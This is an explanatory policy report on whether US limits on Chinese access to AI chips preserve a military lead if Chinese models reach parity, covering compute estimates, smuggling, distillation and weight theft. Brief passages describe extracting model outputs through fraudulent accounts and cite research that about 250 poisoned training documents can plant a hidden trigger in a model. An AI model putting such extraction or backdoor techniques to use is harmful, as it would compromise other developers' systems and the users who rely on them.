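# Chinese access to AI chips and the US military lead: does limiting compute still matter if China has equally capable models?

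## The question and the main answers to it

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports to China of the advanced chips used to build and run artificial intelligence (AI). The stated reason is largely military. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces export controls, widened the restrictions in 2023 with a rule titled *Implementation of Additional Export Controls*. In it, BIS wrote that China wants the chips for the "development and deployment" of AI models that would help it surpass the military capabilities of the United States and its allies.

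Chinese developers have still built models nearly as capable as American ones. If they catch up, whether by training their own models, copying American ones or stealing them, the United States will no longer have better AI, but it will still have many more chips. The question is whether those extra chips would preserve an American military lead, or whether the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, could do what it wants with the models and chips already in China.

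### Training a model and running it

Compute means the computing power of specialised AI chips. Analysts measure it either by the number of chips or by the work those chips do over time, in chip-hours. Developers use it in two ways, as illustrated by DeepSeek-V3, a language model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024.

DeepSeek's engineers first trained the model by feeding a very large body of text through their chips and adjusting the model's internal numbers until it predicted text well. The company says the final training run took 2,788,000 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one AI chip working for one hour). The run used Nvidia H800s, which Nvidia had modified so that it could keep selling to China under the 2022 rules. At an assumed two dollars per GPU-hour, the run cost about $5.6 million. Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington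 think tank, told the House science committee that this figure leaves out the hundreds of experiments that came before the run, so developing the model cost a good deal more.

Training produces a file of numbers, the model's weights. Anyone who has the weights can run the model on suitable chips without repeating the training. DeepSeek published V3's weights for anyone to download, which makes V3 an open-weight model. Someone who stole the weights of a secret model would also need only the chips to run it.

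Running the finished model, which is called inference, takes chip time for every question it answers and every document it summarises, so the total grows with use. Suppose V3's users keep 10,000 chips of the same type busy around the clock (the number is invented). In under twelve days they would use as many GPU-hours as the final training run did, and in a year about 31 times as many. An intelligence service that wants the model to read twice as many intercepted messages needs roughly twice the chip time, but no more training.

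### Two ways in which fewer chips could hold China back

A shortage of chips could delay China's models. Training a leading model takes a large cluster of chips, so a developer with fewer of them reaches a given level later. Until then, the American armed forces would have models that the PLA lacked. *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*, a November 2026 analysis by ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology, measures chip controls by the delay they cause. If Chinese firms reach in June a level of compute that they would otherwise have reached in March, the controls have delayed them by three months.

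That analysis responded to a new rule on remote access, which means renting chips in a data centre abroad instead of importing them. BIS announced the rule in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), where "super intelligence" is the US government's current name for AI. Early reports suggest that the delay is real. According to Lin's *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models*, the Chinese developer Zhipu had expected to release GLM-5.5 in November 2026, and the new restrictions could push it into 2027. Moonshot, another Chinese developer, could go from six months between major releases to more than a year if it lost all its overseas compute. Both forecasts come from unnamed people, and neither company has confirmed them.

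Copying also weakens the protection that delay provides. ChinaTalk's analysts expect the gap in model capability to be narrower than the gap in compute, because a follower can learn from the leader's results, may steal model weights, and can train a model on the outputs of a more capable one (distillation).

The other possibility is that a shortage of chips limits how much AI China can run, however good its models are. An organisation with 1,000 chips can run the same model as one with 10,000 and get equally good answers, but only about a tenth as many in a day. In discussing the remote-access rule, ChinaTalk likewise argues that Chinese firms would need compute to deploy even distilled or stolen models at scale.

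US policy addressed this second concern late. While Nvidia's H20, a chip well suited to inference, was still on sale in China, ChinaTalk's *Ban the H20* criticized the controls for aiming mainly at training hardware and neglecting the chips that run models. Later rules deal with quantity more directly. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review for sales to China of Nvidia's H200 and similar chips. It also capped shipments of each product to China at half the volume that goes to American customers. This cap does little to stop one well-funded laboratory from training one model, and makes more sense as a limit on China's total computing power. The remote-access rule of November 2026 also covers inference. According to the law firm Jones Day's *United States Imposes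 License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), suppliers need a licence when customers use the remote chips to train models for Chinese entities or to supply such entities with models.

All these rules apply to China as a whole. Before 2022 American companies could not sell to known military users, but Allen reports in CSIS's *Blocking China's Access to AI Chips Matters to U.S. National Security* that resellers inside China reliably got the chips to the military. Georgetown University researchers reviewed 21,088 Chinese military contracts from 2020 and found that every purchase of AI chips specified an American product. The controls therefore restrict the whole country's supply of chips, and they affect the PLA only to the extent that it shares in a national shortage.

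The question here concerns the limit on use. To separate that limit from delay, the discussion assumes model parity, meaning that China has models as capable as the best American ones, however it obtained them. This assumption simplifies reality. Lennart Heim, a researcher on compute policy, remarked in ChinaTalk's *AI Geopolitics in the Age of Test-Time Compute* that the line between training and deployment is blurring, since developers already use finished models to write training data and give feedback for the next ones. A country short of chips for inference may therefore find parity hard to keep.

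### Heim's case for counting chips

The best-known argument that chips still matter after parity is Heim's, published as RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025). He made it that spring, when DeepSeek's models had persuaded many people in Washington that the controls had failed. He expected Chinese models to match American ones within the year and thought policymakers would be wrong to panic when they did.

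His explanation is an analogy with factories. A manufacturer with few production lines can still build one excellent flagship product, but it can't build many of them or build them cheaply. A competitor with ten factories spreads its fixed costs over far more units and has capacity left to try out new products. Similarly, a country with less compute can put enough of it into one high-priority training run to produce a competitive model, especially since even American companies spend only a fraction of their compute on training their best models. The shortage instead limits how many companies can work at the frontier, how many models they can train at once and how widely anyone can deploy the results.

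Heim then compares AI systems to "virtual employees". The number an economy can employ depends directly on its compute. He put the American compute advantage at roughly ten times, so the United States could employ about ten times as many AI workers in drug discovery, logistics, industrial robotics and AI research. Their work would raise productivity and speed up innovation, and the advantage would compound. On this view, comparing models on benchmarks, the standard tests of AI ability, is a poor way to judge who leads.

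The figure of ten is approximate. A chart published with the argument gives the United States 77 percent of compute capacity and China 12 percent, a ratio of a little over six. *Recursive Self-Denial*, a December 2026 study by Rhodium Group, puts the 2027 gap at six to twelve times, depending on enforcement. The argument still holds at six. It depends more on the assumption that useful work grows "proportionally", so that six or ten times as many AI workers do close to six or ten times as much of it.

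Heim was writing about the economy, and none of his examples is a military task. He touches on the armed forces only by implication, when he says that productivity and innovation strengthen the underlying factors of national power. Growth and research are a slow route to a military lead. In conversation with ChinaTalk's host, Jordan Schneider, he agreed that models which "think" for minutes or an hour before answering would raise the compute that countries need for national defence, among other things. But a claim about a military lead needs two further assumptions that the factory analogy doesn't support: that military work grows with the number of AI systems running, and that the national shortage reaches the PLA, which could get priority for whatever chips China has.

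Barath Harithas and Heim differ on whether national totals of compute matter, mostly because they ask different questions. Harithas asks whether China can reach parity. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel*, which he wrote, argues that this depends on whether China can concentrate enough chips for at least one laboratory to match the Americans, not on national totals. He thought China probably could for the time being, but that this would become much harder once a single training run needs millions of chips. Heim asks what follows if China does reach parity, and national totals matter for that question.

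### Anthropic's ranking, and two other answers

Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, gives more weight to the models themselves. Its policy paper *2028* (May 2026) divides the US–China competition into four fronts: the intelligence of the models, their adoption at home, their distribution around the world, and each country's political stability through the economic change. It ranks intelligence first. The paper treats compute as essential on every front, for running models as well as training them, but argues that the changes that matter most to the balance of power come from what the best models can do.

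On military uses, Anthropic predicts that when a model gains a new ability, such as in autonomous targeting or finding software vulnerabilities, the government that controls it can field that ability within weeks. It names no armed force that has done so. If the prediction is right, the United States would very quickly lose much of its advantage if China had equally capable models, however many chips each side had. Anthropic's scenario of a neck-and-neck race doesn't test this, because in that scenario Washington has also loosened the chip controls, so China has gained in both chips and models. Anthropic also concedes that China could come out ahead with slightly weaker models if it brought them into its economy and security services faster.

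Anthropic competes with the Chinese laboratories it writes about. It accuses them of using thousands of fraudulent accounts to harvest the outputs of American models, and the measures it recommends, including tighter chip controls and penalties for distillation, would hold back its rivals. This interest is a reason to check its claims about Chinese capabilities against other sources. It matters less for the ranking of the fronts, which readers can judge by the argument for it.

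Two other answers give compute a smaller role. One is that the PLA already has all the chips it needs, as Nvidia, which wants to sell more of them, has claimed. The other is that the lead will go to whichever country puts AI to use faster. Kyle Chan comes close to this view in Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*. He grants that the United States would have the decisive advantage if everything came down to compute, but describes China as pursuing a different approach.

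### What it means for compute to be the binding constraint

These answers differ over which input is scarce. Economists call the input that limits output the binding constraint. An input is binding if a little more of it would produce more military capability. If the extra would go unused, some other input is the constraint.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a headquarters uses an AI model to find ships in satellite images. The satellites deliver 1,000 images an hour, the chips can process 600, and the officers who check the findings can keep up with 800. Compute is the binding constraint, since chips for another 50 images an hour would give the headquarters 50 more images it can act on. Once the chips can process 800, the officers set the limit, and more chips add nothing until the headquarters trains more officers or gets a model with fewer false alarms.

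The answer can vary by task, by the quantities involved, and between the two countries. If both have equally capable models, extra chips preserve an American lead only if a lack of compute limits what the PLA does or American forces can make use of their surplus, and either can be true without the other.

The test also concerns small changes, while export controls can make large ones. If the headquarters had chips for 900 images an hour but processed only 800, it could lose a few chips without losing any output. If its capacity fell to 600, it would lose a quarter of its output. Evidence that the PLA has spare chips today would therefore not settle what much tighter controls could do.

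## How China could match American models with less compute

Heim expected Chinese models to match American ones within 2025. They fell a little short, but came close with far less compute. The research organisation Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index and estimates how many calculations developers used to train their models. Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, released in November 2025, scored 145 on the index. OpenAI's GPT-5, released three months earlier, scored 150, and Epoch estimates that its training used roughly sixteen times as many calculations. xAI's Grok 4 scored 147 with about 120 times as many as Kimi K2 Thinking. Epoch labels both American estimates speculative, but the Chinese run would still be much smaller even if they were far off.

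Chinese developers could close the remaining gap by concentrating scarce chips on one very large training run, using published weights, distilling American models, or stealing American weights. These methods differ greatly in how much compute they require and what developers gain from them.

### Concentrating chips on one run

In a CSIS paper, Barath Harithas projected that by the end of 2025 the United States would have 14.3 million AI chips and China about 4.6 million, not counting smuggled ones. But the largest American training run at the time, by xAI in Memphis, used about 100,000 chips, or some 2 percent of China's projected stock. Harithas compared this to nuclear deterrence, where a country with enough weapons can deter a rival that has more. He thought China could probably build a 100,000-chip cluster already, and might keep pace as American clusters grew to 300,000 or 500,000 chips.

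If training runs keep growing, he expects them to reach the scale at which this stops working, millions of chips for a single model, by 2030. A run on three million chips would have used about two thirds of the Chinese stock he counted. That stock will grow, but larger runs will also take more chips away from other uses, such as running models for a company or a military headquarters.

The 4.6 million figure also overstates what one developer could use. By Harithas's count, 1.9 million were Huawei chips and another 1.9 million were H20s and B20s, which Nvidia made for the Chinese market. Only about 790,000 were A800s and H800s, the family DeepSeek used to train V3, and several large companies had bought them. Training on Huawei chips has been difficult. DeepSeek delayed a model in 2025 after failing to train it on Huawei's chips, according to Semafor's *DeepSeek delays new model over Huawei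 chip failure* (2025). Zhipu and DeepSeek have since worked with Huawei on better systems. Paul Triolo, a consultant whom Lin interviewed, calls 2027 the critical year for finding out whether those systems can sustain long training runs.

No Chinese developer has yet released a model trained at the scale of the largest American ones. ChinaTalk (2026) reported in October that the largest Chinese runs used about 2 × 10²⁵ calculations, a twenty-fifth of Epoch's estimate for Grok 4. That count somewhat understates the Chinese models' capability. Developers short of compute often use a design called mixture of experts, in which a very large model uses only a small part of itself for any given task, so each step of training takes less compute.

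A successful training run of this kind would give China its own model with all its abilities, including any China chose to keep secret. No American company could block the run, and Washington could do so only by limiting the supply of chips. But this approach takes time, and Moonshot's major releases have come about six months apart.

### Using published weights

Downloading an open-weight model takes no training compute. Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, published the weights of GLM-5.2 in June 2026. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government body that tests AI models, downloaded them from a public website and ran the model on its own cloud servers with Nvidia chips, according to its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). A PLA unit with suitable chips could do the same.

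China can gain little American capability by downloading published weights, because the best published weights are already Chinese. CAISI judged that the Chinese model GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release. American companies do not publish the weights of their strongest models, and Epoch AI found that in the first months of 2026 the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by four months on average. The gap was eight points on its index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

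Published weights matter more for spreading a capability inside China than for reaching parity. If one Chinese laboratory matches the Americans and publishes its model's weights, every ministry and military unit has the model too, and nobody can take it back. Beijing may now restrict such publication. In October 2026 China's commerce ministry proposed requiring licences to export the weights of models that pass any of three thresholds: 10²⁶ calculations in training, two trillion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights), or a place in the world's top ten on some measure. The rules cover transfers abroad, so they wouldn't limit the PLA's access, but they could make it harder for a body like CAISI to obtain and test the strongest Chinese models.

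### Distilling American models

To distil a rival's model, a developer opens accounts with the company that runs it, sends the model a very large number of chosen questions and stores the answers, ideally with the reasoning behind them. The developer then trains its own model to answer in the same way. American laboratories commonly distil their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions, as Anthropic acknowledges, but Anthropic objects to competitors distilling Claude against its terms of service.

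Distillation saves only part of the compute. Most compute goes into pretraining, in which a model learns from a huge body of text. Developers then refine the model for particular tasks in post-training. Kyle Chan of Brookings told Lin that blocking distillation would slow the post-training behind intermediate releases, while losing remote access to chips would hurt the large pretraining runs needed for flagship models. A developer that distils still needs a capable base model, but saves on the data and some of the trial and error in post-training.

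How much Chinese companies have gained from distillation is disputed. The main accuser is Anthropic, which alleged in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) that the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had drawn over 16 million exchanges from Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Tom's Hardware reported that Anthropic later accused Alibaba, in a letter to senators, of drawing another 28.8 million. By September, Anthropic had counted nearly 200 million suspicious exchanges, which it attributed to developers including Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu. OpenAI said it had disrupted an effort to extract its models' hidden reasoning, and it linked part of the activity to people associated with Moonshot.

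Moonshot denies that distillation explains its results. It told China's *National Business Daily* in July that the gains in its Kimi K3 model came from original changes to the architecture. DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not publicly responded to the February accusations when TechInformed covered them.

The accusers' figures come from their own monitoring, and an exchange count doesn't measure how much a model improved. There is also some evidence from Reuters, whose journalists reviewed more than 300 Chinese scientific papers, patents, company documents and job advertisements and concluded that Chinese models train on the answers of American ones, according to GSMinfo's *Обмеження США та захист OpenAI і Anthropic загальмували розробку ШІ-моделей у Китаї*, a Ukrainian news item. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* reports that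 an unnamed person told Reuters Moonshot had begun distilling Google's and Meta's models because it found Anthropic's and OpenAI's harder to copy. Moonshot didn't respond to that report. Its denial and the accusations could both be partly right, since a company can improve its architecture and distil as well.

Distillation is unlikely to produce full parity on its own. A developer can copy only the outputs it can get from the stronger model, and only after that model is open to customers. American companies can also limit those outputs. Kimi K3 did much worse than the leading American models on the hardest tasks in a joint British and American cyber test, and The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* offers distillation as a possible explanation. That would make sense if the public versions of American models refuse the questions a copier most wants answered, but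 nobody has shown this.

A single company will struggle to stop distillation if a rival's model remains easy to copy. The law may not help either. In *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*, testimony to a commission that advises Congress on China, Lohn (2026) found it uncertain whether US statutes on computer fraud, copyright or economic espionage prohibit the practice.

### Stealing the weights

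If China stole a model's weights, it would not need to train the model, and it would get all of that version's capabilities, including those the developer withholds from customers. Theft is the only shortcut that could let China match an unreleased model almost immediately.

Lohn, who leads a research team on AI and cybersecurity at Georgetown University, told the commission that China had little reason to steal models until recently, when the best ones began to offer an advantage in cyber operations. Anthropic had not released its Mythos model to the public, so a government would have to steal the model to learn what it could do. AI developers are also easier targets than older defence contractors, since many are young companies with little experience of serious espionage. Still, Lohn's examples of what China has already acquired are researchers, smuggled chips and distilled outputs, and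 he cites no theft of a leading model's weights.

China also has reasons to be wary of a stolen model. Lohn cites research in which as few as 250 documents in the training data were enough to plant a hidden trigger. He also says that leaked Anthropic code contained a routine for poisoning models that try to copy Anthropic's product. An army would have more reason than most users to worry about a trigger it couldn't find. A stolen model is also a fixed copy, so when the American developer released a better model, China would have to steal again or use its own compute to improve its copy.

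*DeepSeek’s success isn’t much of an update on a smaller US-China gap*, an essay from early 2025, argues that China is most likely to match American models by stealing them. It predicts that American security will be too weak to protect the models that matter, up to and including ones that can replace human experts, and will hold only later, for models far beyond human ability. If so, the two countries would differ mainly in their compute, how quickly they could adapt a stolen model, and how well they used it. The author thinks compute would matter most, because the AI systems could themselves speed up adaptation and use, and therefore wants export controls to cover inference chips as well. This argument depends on a guess about future security.

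### How close Chinese models are in late 2026

Chinese models currently trail the best American ones. Artificial Analysis, a firm that scores models on a range of benchmarks, had Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in the lead with 65 points in late November 2026. The best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 47, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. An earlier comparison, Artificial Analysis' *Claude Opus 5 vs GLM-5.2*, gave the American model 51 and the Chinese one 39. The gap widened partly because the firm changed its tests during the autumn, and Chinese models lost some ground on the new ones.

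Tom's Hardware also cites Epoch AI for a gap of six to seven months between Zhipu's GLM-5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5, and treats it as a gap in general intelligence. But Epoch's figure comes from Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, which compared GLM-5.3 with closed American frontier models on cyber tasks only.

Epoch and CAISI give similar estimates of how far Chinese models trail American ones in general ability. Epoch found that Chinese models released between 2023 and the end of 2025 were seven months behind on average, with gaps ranging from four to fourteen months. In May 2026 CAISI put DeepSeek's V4 Pro about eight months behind, and in July it found GLM-5.2 roughly level with OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which was six months older. However, Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reports that Stanford University's AI Index suggests Chinese models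 have largely erased the American advantage.

The gap may now grow. The November rule on overseas chips is one cause of delay, and better defences against distillation are another. A person familiar with Zhipu's plans told Reuters that these defences had already helped to delay GLM-5.5, a model of about three trillion parameters. Moonshot's Kimi K4 could slip to around the middle of 2027, and a person familiar with that company said capacity inside China couldn't replace what it rents abroad. Chan also expects the gap to widen in the near term.

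### What equal scores can hide

Even if a Chinese model tied the best American one on a public ranking, the two might not be equally useful. CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 and two American models, in percent, show how much depends on the test:

| Benchmark | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (school competition mathematics, public) | 98.6 | 97.1 | 100.0 |
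| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions, public) | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (repairing real software, public) | 75.3 | 87.1 | 81.0 |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language, private) | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 |

All three models score near the maximum on the mathematics test, so its scores don't separate them. PortBench is harder, and CAISI has never published it, so no developer could have trained for it. Havard Tveit Ihle of the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment found the same pattern more widely: Chinese models were four to six months behind on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. He thinks Chinese laboratories may be unintentionally training their models for the public tests, according to Hindustan Times' *China is having another AI moment*. *GLM-5.3*, from the AI research newsletter Interconnects, reports that companies across the industry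 commonly buy training data for the benchmarks on which they lag.

Models that score almost the same on short tests can also differ widely on long tasks. Suppose one model gets each step of a job right 99 percent of the time and another 97 percent, and neither can recover from a mistake. On a job of 100 steps, the first succeeds about 37 percent of the time and the second about 5 percent. Real models do catch some of their errors, but in cyber tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, open-weight models were still about four months behind frontier models on short tasks and about seven months behind on long simulated attacks, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. The institute treats the second figure as weaker evidence because it comes from fewer tests.

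Rankings of public models also leave out what companies hold back. CAISI tested Anthropic's Mythos Preview, and ran the American models with some safeguards switched off to measure their full ability. The US government may therefore be able to use abilities that customers can't buy. A Chinese model could match the best American product on sale and still be behind in cyber operations, where companies have been most cautious about release.

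Comparisons of Chinese and American models can also understate China's strength. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, judge GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 capable of many of the coding and agent tasks that earn Anthropic most of its money, so a lag of some months may not matter much for ordinary work. China could also be hiding some of its capabilities. Harithas expects Beijing to conceal any major breakthrough until it is fully developed, and thinks the United States might learn of it only one to two years later.

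## How large the compute gap is and what export controls do to it

Estimates of the American lead in AI compute range from about threefold to 26-fold. The low estimate is Harithas's projection of chip numbers for the end of 2025, and the high one compares what Nvidia and Huawei will produce in 2026. Both could be accurate, because they count different things.

### What the estimates count

Harithas counted each chip as one, whatever its speed. Other analysts convert chips into H100-equivalents, based on the Nvidia H100, which began shipping in 2022. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* divides the peak number of 8-bit calculations a chip can do per second by the same figure for an H100, then multiplies by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 does about 2.3 times as many calculations as an H100, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

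This conversion makes a large difference to China's total. Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, to produce 1.5 million of its Ascend chips in 2026 and Nvidia to produce 5.9 million, a ratio of about four to one. But Nvidia's chips are on average about seven times as powerful, so its expected output is 23 million H100-equivalents to Huawei's 880,000, or 26 to one. Even that ratio may understate Nvidia's lead, because its software is more mature and its customers get closer to their chips' specified speeds. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as buggy, unstable and poorly documented.

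H100-equivalents measure processing power but not memory, which matters a great deal for inference. A model first reads the prompt, and processing power usually limits how fast it can do that. It then writes the answer a small piece at a time, and memory speed is usually the limit because the chip has to read the model's weights from memory again for each piece. The best AI chips therefore carry high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of fast memory that sit beside the processor.

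Nvidia's H20 has little processing power but very fast memory. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), an estimate of chip smuggling, counts the nearly $18 billion worth of H20s that China imported as 220,000 H100-equivalents. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, equates a $16 billion order with about 1.3 million H20s. At that price, China bought nearly 1.5 million, so Epoch AI's count treats each as about 0.15 of an H100. But the institute reports that an H20 runs inference 20 percent faster than an H100. The 0.15 figure is better for training or reading very long documents, while 1.2 is closer for writing answers.

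Estimates also differ in which chips they count as a country's. American companies own data centres abroad, and Chinese companies rent chips in Malaysia, so the chips inside a country are not the same as the chips its companies own or use. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) notes that the location of a system in its data does not necessarily determine who uses it, because many owners rent out their systems over the internet.

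Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that at the end of 2025 five large American companies (Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle) owned over 70 percent of the world's AI compute and Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent. The Chinese figure leaves out smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. In a separate database of large computing clusters, Epoch AI found in May 2025 that about three-quarters of the clusters' performance was located in the United States and 15 percent in China. Staff at the Federal Reserve (2026) treat the Chinese figures in this database as a lower bound because little information about China's clusters is public.

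According to the newest estimate, in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* (October 2026), 72 percent of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including the chips China makes itself. The estimate uses customs records.

Epoch AI also estimates the size of individual data centres, partly from satellite images of their cooling equipment. Its *Huawei Horinger* estimates that a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia had the equivalent of 81,000 H100s in August 2026. That is 7 percent of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre.

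| Estimate | What it counts | United States | China | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harithas, end of 2025 (projected) | AI chips, each counted as one | 14.3 million | 4.6 million | 3 to 1 |
| Epoch AI, May 2025 | Performance of known clusters, by location | about 75% | 15% | 5 to 1 |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Compute acquired since 2022, by country | 72% | about 10% | 7 to 1 |
| Epoch AI, end of 2025 | Compute by owner, without smuggled or rented chips | over 70% (five companies) | just over 5% | about 13 to 1 |
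| Epoch AI, August 2026 | One data centre in each country, in H100-equivalents | about 1.2 million (Colossus 2) | 81,000 (Horinger) | 14 to 1 |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | A year's production, in H100-equivalents | 23 million (Nvidia) | 880,000 (Huawei) | 26 to 1 |
| Epoch AI, through 2028 | The same, if Huawei had only Chinese-made HBM | 100% (Nvidia) | about 1% (Huawei) | 100 to 1 |

The customs-based estimate is the most useful comparison of the two countries because it accounts for chip speed, covers several years and includes Chinese production. The last three rows are not national totals. The Horinger comparison matters most for training, where a developer needs many chips in one place. A country can run finished models in hundreds of smaller data centres, so for inference the national total matters more than the largest site. The Huawei comparison leaves out chips that China has imported, smuggled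 or rented, and those made by other Chinese companies.

### Where China's compute comes from

The Institute for Progress also estimates, according to the Hindustan Times, that remote access provides nearly a quarter of China's supply and smuggled chips another fifth. That leaves a little over 55 percent for chips that China made itself or imported legally.

Chinese production has become more important as legal imports have dwindled. Epoch AI found that Huawei overtook Nvidia during 2025 as the leading source of computing power in China, at least on paper, partly because Nvidia's official exports had paused. Other measures rank Huawei lower. Everbright Securities, a Chinese broker, estimates that Huawei had a fifth of the country's AI processor market in 2025, about double its share two years earlier. The bank UBS estimates the combined share of all domestic chipmakers at 40 percent.

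Many of these domestic chips contain foreign parts. Epoch AI breaks down Huawei's expected 2026 production of 1.5 million chips by the memory they use. About 430,000 will carry HBM that Huawei stockpiled from Samsung or smuggled in during 2025, and another 80,000 will carry other smuggled HBM. About 750,000 will use slower memory, which makes them better suited to processing prompts than generating answers. Only about 240,000 will have Chinese-made HBM. CXMT, China's largest memory maker, has begun producing HBM3, a generation that South Korean companies began shipping in 2022, but only a fifth of its output is usable. Epoch AI's figure for Huawei's output on Chinese memory alone is so low because it assumes that Huawei will use up its foreign stockpile this year.

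Smuggling is the hardest source to measure. Epoch AI's central estimate is that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, about a third of all the compute in the country. This figure blends two estimates. The first, about 530,000, starts with the roughly 282,000 H100-equivalents in cases alleged by prosecutors and journalists, discounts them for false or exaggerated claims, and assumes that investigators had detected roughly a quarter of the trade. The second, about 700,000, multiplies the number of dealers selling banned chips in China by the number of chips each might sell in a year, and adds an allowance for buyers who arrange their own shipments.

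This estimate could be far off, and Epoch AI gives a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The largest smuggling cases are still allegations. US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips through a front company, but the only chips that the indictment explicitly describes as reaching China were worth $510 million. Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, according to press reports, and Nvidia could account for only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Trade statistics offer some independent support. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

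Epoch AI's figure of a third and the Institute for Progress's figure of a fifth are closer than they look, because Epoch AI's total leaves out rented chips. If rented chips provide a quarter of the compute China uses, a third of the compute from chips inside the country is a quarter of the total.

Chinese companies differ widely in how much computing power they rent. Triolo told Lin that Moonshot and Alibaba rely more heavily on overseas data centres than developers that train on a mixture of Nvidia and domestic hardware. Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance have large stockpiles of Nvidia chips, according to the Hindustan Times, and get priority for the best domestic ones. Smaller laboratories have far fewer alternatives to renting.

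### The rules of 2022 and 2023, and the parts that reached Huawei

In October 2022 BIS restricted sales to China of chips above certain performance limits. Chinese companies could still buy Nvidia's H800, the modified chip on which DeepSeek trained V3, for nearly seven months, until BIS tightened the limits in October 2023 and blocked that chip too. Nvidia introduced the H20 the following year. In early 2025 the Institute for Progress estimated that China already had roughly a million H20s and that three Chinese companies had ordered 1.3 million more.

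These first rules therefore reduced the speed of the chips China could buy more than their number. The H20 met the rules because BIS limited only a chip's processing power and the density of that power, so Nvidia could still include very fast memory. The institute proposed limiting memory speed too.

The 2023 rules also made it harder for Chinese companies to order chips through overseas affiliates. Many rented chips instead, especially in South-East Asia, as AFP reports in The Straits Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs*.

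Huawei designs its own chips but needs a factory to make the dies, the pieces of silicon that do the calculations. The best factories belong to the Taiwanese company TSMC, which US rules barred from making them for Huawei. Huawei used shell companies to buy more than two million advanced dies from TSMC anyway. Its Ascend 910C uses two dies, so this was enough for about a million chips. Plans for the controls on HBM also leaked nearly six months before the controls took effect in December 2024, and the institute reports that Huawei used the time to stockpile a year's supply.

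BIS tried to stop further purchases of this kind in early 2025 with a rule requiring chip factories to check who their customers are. But Huawei kept using the parts it already had well after that. One laboratory took apart a 910C, Huawei's leading chip of 2025, and found TSMC dies and South Korean memory inside. Huawei's production of 800,000 chips that year therefore does not show how many China can make without foreign parts. The controls on those parts will have their full effect only when the stockpiles run out.

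### The H20, the H200 and China's refusal

The United States began requiring licences for the H20 in April 2025, which stopped legal sales. Nvidia sold no H20s in China in the quarter that ended in July, according to Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive*. Smugglers made up some of the difference. The *Financial Times* reported that more than $1 billion worth of banned AI chips entered China between April and July. At the prices and mix of chips that Epoch AI assumes, that was about 44,000 H100-equivalents, about a fifth of the 220,000 that China had imported legally as H20s.

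The US lifted the restriction that July, but China then restricted H20 imports, and its restrictions became the main limit on legal supply.

In January 2026 BIS went further and made possible capped sales of the H200, which is about as powerful as the H100 and has more memory. Applicants must show that the exports won't reduce the manufacturing capacity available to American customers, according to Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation*.

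The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), another think tank, estimated in *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China* that about 890,000 chips could go to China under the cap, raising the country's total processing power by more than 250 percent over its projected 2026 level. The gain for inference would be larger because of the H200's memory. With 280,000 of the chips, DeepSeek would have as much compute as Colossus 2 had in March 2026. IAPS also argued that the United States could not keep the chips from military users once they were in China.

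The 250 percent figure depends on a very low starting point. BIS's measure of computing power rates an H200 and an H100 about the same, so 890,000 H200s are about 890,000 H100-equivalents. They would raise China's total by 250 percent only if it started at about 360,000 or less. Epoch AI's estimates imply that China already had about 1.9 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, including smuggled chips, and Huawei should add 880,000 in 2026. The H200s would therefore increase China's end-of-2025 stock by a little under half, adding about as much compute as Huawei supplies in a year.

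*China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, calculates that three million H200s would give China more compute than its own industry could produce until at least 2028 or 2029. Three million is more than three times the number IAPS thinks the cap allows.

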